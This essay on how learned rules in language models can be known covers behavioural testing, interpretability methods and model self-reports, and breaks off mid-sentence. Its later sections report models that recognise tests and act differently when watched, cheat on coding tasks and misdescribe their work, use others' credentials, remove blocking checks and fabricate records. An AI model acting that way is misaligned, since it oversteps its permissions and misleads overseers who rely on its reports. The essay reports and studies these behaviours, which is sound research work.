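# How the Learned Internal Rules of AI Systems Can Be Known

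## Behaviour, learned rules and self-reports

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers write a training procedure, not the rules by which the model answers. They run this procedure on a very large body of text, and the resulting model can translate, write code or do sums by methods that nobody specified. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that these methods "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

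A learned rule is a stable pattern in how a trained network internally turns inputs into outputs, which no programmer wrote. The network need not contain a statement of the rule. This makes it hard to say how anyone could know what the rule is, and whether the system's own account of it deserves any weight.

### Training, weights and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The computation is a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. In a transformer, the design behind models like Claude, some layers move information between positions in the text and others process the information at each position.

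The network's weights are the numbers that determine what these operations do, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights over an enormous number of steps. Each step compares the model's prediction for a stretch of real text with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on examples chosen to give an existing model a particular skill or manner.

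Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. They change with every token, whereas the weights stay the same across conversations.

No one can predict which rules training will produce, because the training procedure scores only the output. If two settings of the weights predict the text equally well, they get the same score, however differently they work inside. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) cites earlier work on very small transformers in which several distinct algorithms solved the same task. Developers also can't simply read the rule off the finished weights, because the weights have no labels and a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) typically takes part in many unrelated functions.

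### How one model adds 36 and 59

Addition illustrates the problem well because everyone knows the right answer and most people know one way to get it. A model that gives 95 for 36 + 59 might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might work through the columns as children do at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, uses neither method.

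Their method replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of 30 million artificial units called features, each of which tends to respond to something a person can recognise. They then trace which features influence which others on a given input. To find out what the features active during addition respond to, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 problems of the form a + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99.

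For 36 + 59, the trace splits into two parallel paths. The first is approximate, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second is exact but covers only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a sort of lookup table, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two results combine to give 95.

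This works because numbers ending in 5 lie ten apart, so 95 is the only one within five of 92. An idealised version of the procedure takes an estimate E and a last digit d, and outputs the number n that ends in d and satisfies |n − E| < 5. If the estimate is always off by less than five, n is the correct sum for every pair of numbers. The schoolbook method adds the ones, carries 1 if they come to ten or more, and then adds the tens and the carry. It also gives the correct sum for every pair. The real features are messier than this idealisation, but two procedures with different intermediate steps can still agree on every output.

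Lindsey and colleagues also checked that the lookup feature causally affects the model's output. It is active even in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as academic citations, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. In one citation the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum 9 + 9 does.

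After the model answered 95 in a single word, they asked how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The trace for the answer 95 in that conversation showed the same set of features as the trace for the bare sum, which suggests that the conversational setting had not switched the model to the schoolbook method.

The reply is partly right, since the model does have something like a memorised table for adding single digits. But the researchers found nothing corresponding to the carry. Their explanation is that, during training, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions.

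The behaviour here is the output 95. The learned rule is the pair of paths that produces it, and the self-report is the model's claim that it carried the one. A self-report is also an output, so it can count as evidence both as a statement that may be true and as more behaviour to explain.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, that their published examples are the successes, and that the artificial features reproduce the original network imperfectly. Dalton regards the results as suggestive rather than definitive evidence about algorithms in large models. Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons that work in parallel, each producing the digit for one position in the answer.

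The carry in particular has been hard to locate. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, looked for a "carry the one" variable in a Llama model and at first seemed to find it in the middle layers. But in the examples used, the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer. With examples that broke this link, the supposed carry variable failed completely. Dalton used a simple statistical classifier to read the carry from the activations of a different open model. But in 64 test pairs, replacing the relevant activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the complete answer that a changed carry should give. Dalton does not conclude that the model has no carry, because the replacement may have been in the wrong place, or the carry may be spread over the network in a form the method cannot move.

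### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The schoolbook method correctly describes Haiku's correct sums but still seems to be the wrong account of how Haiku gets them. Philosophers of language met the same difficulty with grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970, reprinted 1972), Quine distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and the other more streamlined, that generate the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them.

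Behaviour fits a rule when the rule describes it correctly, but the rule guides the behaviour only if it is among the causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that she doesn't need to know.

For Quine, a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it. He was questioning the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that speakers implicitly follow one particular grammar, although they cannot state it (philosophers call this tacit knowledge). Quine asked what evidence could show which grammar speakers follow, since equivalent grammars allow exactly the same sentences. He allowed that the transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to make might be evidence, but he did not think asking speakers would help. If one grammar divides a sentence ABC into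 AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC, asking a speaker which parts are the real ones is no use while nobody, including the linguist, can say what would make them real.

Scholars still dispute whether Chomsky had a good answer. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that he did, but argues against it. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, sides with Chomsky and thinks the critics have repeated the same misunderstanding for decades.

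The addition case does not fit neatly into Quine's scheme. Haiku states the schoolbook rule, which fits its correct sums but does not appear to cause them. The two-path rule does appear to cause them, but Haiku does not state it. In Quine's strict sense, a rule guides behaviour only if it causes the behaviour and the system can state it, and neither rule appears to meet both conditions. For a trained network, the causal condition is the one that matters, so a learned rule guides the output if it is part of what produces the output, whether or not the system can state it. This is close to the intermediate notion that Quine found obscure, and his demand for criteria applies to it in full.

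### Standing rules and momentary states

Haiku's way of adding is a standing rule, which was in its weights before anyone typed 36 + 59 and applies to many other sums. The activity that represents "the sum is near 92" is a momentary state, which exists only while the network processes this sum. A rule at work produces a series of these states, but someone who knew only that the network represented "near 92" at a certain moment would not know how it adds 17 and 25.

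*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report their momentary states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, where he asked whether it detected an injected thought. Under the most favourable settings, the best models detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

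Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, put a standing rule into a model instead. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes of some product. One character, Gregor Samsa, might give different weights to a washing machine's noise and its price. They fine-tuned the model only on which of two products each character would choose. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked it to state the preferences as numbers.

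A model might succeed at either kind of task and fail at the other. In Lindsey's experiment, the state is present in the activations when the model is questioned, and a mechanism that reacts to anything unusual there might be enough to detect it. In the experiment with the characters, the rule lies in the weights, and the network has to apply it to a question quite unlike those it was trained on.

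### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report is accurate, or "faithful" as many researchers call it, if it matches what the system does. Atkinson and colleagues measure this by inferring a model's preferences from its choices and correlating them with the preferences it reports. Their model largely learned the intended preferences before its reports became accurate. Partway through training, its choices already followed those preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (about 0.25). Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

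A self-report is grounded if it is accurate and the state or rule it describes caused it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey illustrates the gap between accuracy and grounding with a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model may produce it only because training taught it to, without examining its own architecture. Similarly, a network that adds by carrying might explain its method in words learned from textbooks. Its report would be accurate but ungrounded, because it would give the same explanation if it added in some other way. To test for grounding, researchers therefore have to change the state and see whether the report changes with it.

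Atkinson and colleagues use the word "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) defines it very similarly, as an accurate description of an internal state or mechanism that is causally linked to what it describes. Lindsey adds two conditions. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text that the model has already written and could reread, and the report must come from an internal representation of the state as the model's own. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four conditions. A plausible, sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from the process it describes is a confabulation, and the explanation about carrying the one looks like an example.

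### Evidence for a rule nobody wrote

Evidence about what a network has learned comes from three sources. The first is behaviour, meaning the network's outputs over many inputs, including its mistakes. The second is inspection of its weights and activations, a field known as interpretability. Inspection includes interventions, which are deliberate changes to weights or activations to see the effect on the output, such as the swap that turned 1995 into 1998. The third is self-report.

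Any of these can fail to settle which rule a system uses. Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The answer 95 fits a memorised table, the schoolbook method and the two paths, and the speech of Quine's schoolboys fits both grammars. More evidence of the same kind sometimes settles the question, as when two methods lead to different mistakes. If two rules give the same output for every possible input, outputs cannot distinguish them and another kind of evidence is needed. How far inspection or self-report can supply it is disputed.

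Scientists are in a comparable position with laws of nature. Quine himself mentioned falling bodies, which obey the law of falling bodies in the sense that the law fits what they do. People observe the bodies and not the law, yet they claim to know the law. Philosophers disagree about what people know when they know a law. The Humean account, named after David Hume, treats a law as just the pattern of particular events, while a governing account treats it as something further that constrains or produces the pattern. A learned rule can likewise be understood as just a compact description of what a network does, or as something in the network that makes it do so.

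## Behaviour as the evidence for a learned rule

People who use or regulate an AI system mostly want to know what it will do. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often the summaries will be wrong, and how the model produces them matters only so far as it affects that. The behavioural view applies this to learned rules in general, holding that to know a system's rule is to know which outputs it gives for which inputs. If two supposed rules would lead to the same outputs in every possible circumstance, nothing that anyone could observe or suffer depends on which one the system has, so the difference between them is an unnecessary assumption.

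A defender of this view would say that Quine's two groups of schoolboys speak the same English and that no further fact about their grammar is worth looking for. John Earman and John Roberts make a similar argument about laws of nature. They argue that nobody could know the laws if the laws could differ while every particular event stayed the same.

### Rules as dispositions

A learned rule also applies to inputs the system hasn't received yet, so it can't just be a list of past outputs. The behavioural view therefore treats rules as dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), gave the example of brittle glass. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, which can be true even if nothing ever strikes it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan,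 2026) uses "disposition" in this sense for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

A network's dispositions are easier to study than a person's. Nobody can take a person back to yesterday morning and put a question to them in different words. Developers can do this with a model, because they can save the weights and run them on any input as often as they like, each time from the same starting point. But they can't run every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 different inputs of only twenty tokens, so any set of tests is a tiny sample of what the model would do. (Saul Kripke, with his invented operation "quus", raised the further doubt that even a complete set of dispositions might not settle which rule someone follows.)

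### Inputs that separate one rule from another

A small sample can still be informative if the tester picks inputs for which the candidate rules give different results. If a model might have added 36 + 59 by looking up the answer in a memorised table, long and unusual sums would test this, because the table has no entry for them. Mistakes can help to distinguish the schoolbook method from Haiku's two paths. Forgetting to carry gives 85, which is ten too low, and is possible only in sums that require carrying. In the idealised two-path procedure, a bad estimate can make the answer ten too high or ten too low. An estimate of 101 for 36 + 59 leads to 105, and an estimate of 70 for 32 + 45, which requires no carrying, leads to 67.

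Kaplan's work shows how careful a purely behavioural test can be. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, and measured changes in behaviour such as seeking resources or complying with harmful requests. To learn how much difference chance alone produces, he compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Where he found no change, he calculated how large a change the test could have missed. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

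One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. So a behavioural test found the change, but only with reasoning off, a setting that a tester might easily have skipped. Kaplan had a reason to try it, because readings of the model's activations had already changed while its answers had not.

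### Orbits without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a behavioural test of whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the physics behind them. The seventeenth-century astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explained why the orbits are ellipses and also applied to problems other than orbits. A model that had learned Newton's laws should therefore be able to apply them to new problems.

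The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its only task was to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then looked at how the model generalised from a little new information. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 examples with the values of a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and examined its predictions for other orbits. A model that used the Newtonian state would tend to give similar answers for similar states. But the fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for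 very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The team also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, the team used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's force predictions. The program returned five different formulas, all nonsensical as physics, and three did not contain the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state.

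They found something similar with the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. They measured how often a fine-tuned model gives the same answer to two move sequences that lead to the same board, and how often it gives different answers when the boards differ. On these measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real boards. The original training only required the models to predict legal next moves.

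This result strongly supports the behavioural view, because Vafa and colleagues reached it entirely from outputs. The orbit model had seemed successful on ordinary tests of prediction, and a better behavioural test corrected that impression. But Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a candidate theory to test against. It could not have found Newtonian mechanics in a model if nobody had already thought of the theory. The method also examines how a network learns, which is not quite the same as the rule it already follows. A network might compute something like a force when predicting orbits and still fail to reuse it after fine-tuning. The failure to transfer is therefore good evidence against a general Newtonian rule, but it does not rule out every narrower use of one.

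### Different processing behind the same outputs

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. It would converse as well as a person for the hour, but only by looking up strings. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on which answers it would produce.

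No one could build this machine, since the list would be too long to store. A defender of the behavioural view can therefore argue that a real network, which has limited room, can't be relying on a list alone if it does well on a wide range of inputs that it never saw in training. Freeborn (2026) makes a similar argument in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a pattern in data as real if some description of it is shorter than the full list and predicts better than chance. A system that has only memorised its training data has found no such pattern. Success on new data can show the difference, but success on the training data can't, because, as Freeborn recounts, researchers found in 2017 that networks which generalise well on real labels can also memorise completely random ones.

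Block's argument is about what is possible in principle, so the machine's impracticality does not refute it. For real networks, the more realistic possibility is that several compact rules fit the same tests. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained the same design repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models scored almost equally on the standard test but differed much more under stress tests, for instance on medical images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The standard scores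 did not predict which model would do badly on the stress tests.

Later work on orbits shows that a small design choice can affect which rule a network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had missed Newton's law. One reason they give is that the original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions lie near each other. They gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each one could use. From the activations of a network that used only two positions, they could read off the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100 positions, the fit for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

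The network with the longer memory, which Liu and colleagues call Keplerian, also made the more accurate predictions. Someone who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on orbits would pick the one that seems to lack Newton's law. The setting was simpler than in the original study, with one planet and a fixed sun. Also, a network does not necessarily use a quantity that researchers can read from its activations. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a network that predicts better has learned a deeper rule.

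### How much a clean test record proves

Even if a tester cares only about the failure rate, passing every test proves less than one might expect. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least one test. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

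After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. At that rate, ten million uses of the model would produce about 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses would take thirty million tests with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but often they are not. One of Kaplan's test sets has 180 questions, but these are six paraphrases each of 30 basic questions, so he counts only 30 as independent. If a model passed all 180, treating them as independent would give a bound of about 1.7%, whereas 30 independent tests would give about 10%.

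A more serious condition is that the inputs in use must come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language the tests left out. The clean record provides no evidence about these requests, and if the model fails on all of them, ten million uses will contain 100,000 failures, ten times the number at the bound. Any feasible test from outside can miss a rule that only rare inputs trigger.

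### Models that recognise tests

Some models can detect when someone is testing them, which can create a gap between their failure rates in testing and in ordinary use that is hard to remove. Suppose a model fails at rate t on inputs it classifies as tests and at rate r on inputs it classifies as real. If it classifies a share a of test inputs and a share b of inputs in ordinary use as tests, its failure rate is at + (1 − a)r in testing and bt + (1 − b)r in use. The gap is (a − b)(t − r). It is zero if the model cannot distinguish tests from use, so that a = b, or if it behaves the same either way, so that t = r. Otherwise, more tests of the same kind do not help, because they only measure the failure rate in testing more precisely.

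There is fairly strong evidence that models can tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. The study did not measure whether models raise the question without being asked, or whether they act on the answer.

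Many models rarely mention that they might be in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. But Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from its Sonnet 5 model than from earlier ones, and models may often be aware of a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, activations suggested awareness of a test in 6.5% of conversational turns where the output gave no sign of it. The output mentioned a test in about 1% of turns.

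Whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested or watched seems to depend on the model and the situation. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models faced everyday dilemmas under a rule. How often they followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether they were told that someone might monitor their answers or that no one would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this single task and calls the work very tentative.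 By contrast, Kaplan cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

The most informative comparison is between a test and real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who checked whether six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of the company's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. All six did worse in the test than in the real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when tested.

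The reason may be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the purpose as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. If the pattern holds, though, developers can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better under observation, because the error can go in either direction and its size depends on the model's guess about what the tester is measuring.

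### Wider tests and monitoring in use

A defender of the behavioural view can accept all of this and reply that developers should gather more and better behavioural evidence. They can test models under more settings, as Kaplan did when he switched reasoning off. They can fine-tune a model and see what carries over, as Vafa and colleagues did. They can also use other AI systems to look for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI's automated auditors found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records.

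Each of these methods has a limitation. A deliberate search for failures finds them faster than random sampling does, but if it finds none, it gives no 3/n bound, because its inputs are not a random sample. Tests after fine-tuning apply to a network with different weights. Realistic simulations help only while they remain convincing, and OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can expose even a simulation built from real conversations.

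Monitoring a system in use avoids the problem of artificial tests because it samples the use itself. But it catches a failure only after it has happened, and only if someone recognises it as a failure. When peralice first read the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed slightly from those in its code. Past monitoring is also a poor guide once a provider changes the model. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

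The argument about idle posits applies only to rules that agree on every possible input. The rules that worry developers agree on every input anyone has tried but would differ on others. Which rule a network has affects its future behaviour, and past outputs may not reveal the rule in time.

The behavioural view could also count as behaviour whatever a network does after researchers alter its activations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report of such an experiment on the model of that name. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to recognising tests, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. According to Anthropic, the model may be more open to misuse in real use than it appeared in tests, or the same representations may help it spot misuse wherever it occurs. The evidence came from outputs, but researchers needed access to the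 inside of the network to obtain it.

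## Inspection as the evidence for a learned rule

Two networks that give the same answers can respond differently when someone alters their activations. Many interpretability researchers consider these responses the best evidence of which rule a network has. They take a learned rule to be a causal structure in the network, made up of the internal states that lead from inputs to outputs. For them, knowing the rule means finding that structure and showing that altering it changes the outputs as expected from the rule.

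Quine asked what evidence could show which of two equivalent grammars a speaker follows. Developers can record every activation in a network and rerun an input with one number changed, which nobody can do with a speaker's brain. They still need to explain which results would show that a rule guides the outputs.

### One cause behind many outputs

The philosopher Martin Davies gave such an account in 1990, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it. It conforms to the rule if only its outputs match it. Davies's tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system stores no statement of the rule, but the rule describes a structure that causes the outputs. Budding explains Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge with an imagined network that completes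 sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Semantic description requires inputs and outputs that stand for something. Sentences do, so an observer can group them by the fact they concern. For example, all the ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is belong in one group.

Causal systematicity, the main condition, requires the network's processing to follow the same grouping. One mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must help produce every answer about the Eiffel Tower, and another must help produce every answer about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers.

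Syntactic structure requires the inputs in a group to share some physical property, such as a pattern of activation, that sets off their common mechanism. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

These conditions can be tested by experiment. If one mechanism handles every question about the Eiffel Tower, altering it should change all those answers and no others. In the memorising network, altering one entry should change one answer. This is the kind of criterion Quine demanded. Haiku's feature for "6 plus 9" looks like a causal common factor, since it is active in both sums and citations, and swapping it changed a predicted year.

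Davies thought that standard neural networks could not meet the third condition. They represent a word by a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" gets one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may have no common property that could trigger a shared mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity can trigger the same processing.

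Similar patterns could still lead to different processing, so her case depends on experiments that alter a network. She relies on Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT-J, an early open model, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers did the most to bring the answer back. The team then edited the weights in a middle layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also gave this answer to most paraphrases of the prompt, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

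Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits at the layers Meng's method identified. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can write a new fact at a layer, but not that the network stored the old fact there. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adds that the edit works in only one direction. When asked which tower Rome has, the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower. The common factor that Meng and colleagues altered seems to link the tower to a city, but not to be a general representation of where the tower stands.

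### Probes, removal and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network trained on Othello represents a black piece on square e4. They run the network on many games, record the activations h at one layer, and label each record by whether the piece was there. If the probe is linear, as most are, they then fit weights v and a constant b so that v·h + b is positive when the piece is there and negative when it is not. If the probe also classifies new positions correctly, the activations at that layer contain the information.

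But the network may not use that information, since a probe finds a correlation and activations correlate with many things. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), whose work on Othello Chalmers describes, therefore also altered the activations from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one. The network's moves then suited a white piece. Vafa and colleagues' results with Othello concern what a network reuses after fine-tuning, so they do not contradict this finding.

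Researchers test whether a network needs a component by removing it, which they call ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists four ways to do this: setting the component's activation to zero, to its average, to a random value, or to its value on some other input. If the outputs get worse, the component contributed something, but removal alone does not show what. Zero may also be a value the component never normally takes, and later layers may fail just because they receive something unfamiliar. If the outputs stay the same, another component may have done the removed component's job.

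Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs:

1. The network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researchers save its activations.
2. It processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. It processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the researchers replace the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one from the first run.

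If the third answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to produce that change in this sentence. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and position, and for many pairs of sentences. The literature can be confusing because the technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

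Patching can only show what differs between the two runs. Both sentences should continue with the name of a city, so the experiment can't show how the network predicts a city rather than another kind of word. The direction of copying also matters. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. If a researcher replaces A in a successful run, B still produces the right answer, and the researcher might conclude that A plays no part. Copying A from the successful run into a failed one restores the right answer, which shows that A can produce it.

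### Matched interventions

A learned rule usually has several steps, and patching one activation tests only one of them. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that applies to a whole algorithm. Under this standard, an algorithm describes a network if intervening on the algorithm and making the corresponding intervention on the network give corresponding results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both methods always give the same outputs, as Quine's two grammars do. But if the intermediate sum in 1 + 2 + 3 is replaced with the one from 4 + 5 + 7, the answers differ. If the network adds the first two numbers first, the replacement is 4 + 5 = 9, and the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If it adds the last two first, the replacement is 5 + 7 = 12, and the answer becomes 1 + 12 = 13.

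To test whether the network uses the first algorithm, a researcher picks out the activations that might hold the sum of the first two numbers. She copies them from the network's run on 4 + 5 + 7 into its run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the network then answers 12 (4 + 5 + 3), the result supports her hypothesis, and she repeats the test with other pairs of problems.

In general, let X be an intermediate variable of an algorithm H, and let Π be the activations in the network N that supposedly correspond to it. For a base input b and a source input s, the test compares two outputs:

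H(b, with X set to its value on s) = N(b, with Π set to its value on s)

Given this pairing of variables with activations, H is a causal abstraction of N if the two sides agree for every such intervention, including those that change several variables at once. One mismatch is a counterexample, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates. Real networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of interventions that match, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

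A variable may be spread over many neurons, so Π need not be a set of particular ones. Some methods search for the combination of neurons that gives the best match. Dalton's failed attempt to change the carry was a test of the same general kind.

Causal abstraction does not remove the problem of sampling. The theory does not specify which interventions to try, and a poor choice can flatter a wrong hypothesis, as happened with the supposed carry variable in *MIB*. Even with a good choice, researchers can try only some of the possible pairs, so the 3/n bound applies here too. (Several different algorithms may also pass the same tests.)

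### Addition modulo 113

The best-known analysis of a complete learned rule is of a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This is like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. If the sum is 113 or more, one subtracts 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

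There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It quickly memorized the training problems but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking. Anyone could tell from its answers that it no longer relied on memory alone, but not how it solved the problems it hadn't been trained on.

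The researchers found that the network turns numbers into angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called a frequency. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa. With k = 1, each step from one number to the next turns the point by 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees. Removing one full turn, which is the same as subtracting 113 from 150, leaves 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37.

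To add the angles, the network multiplies and combines their coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

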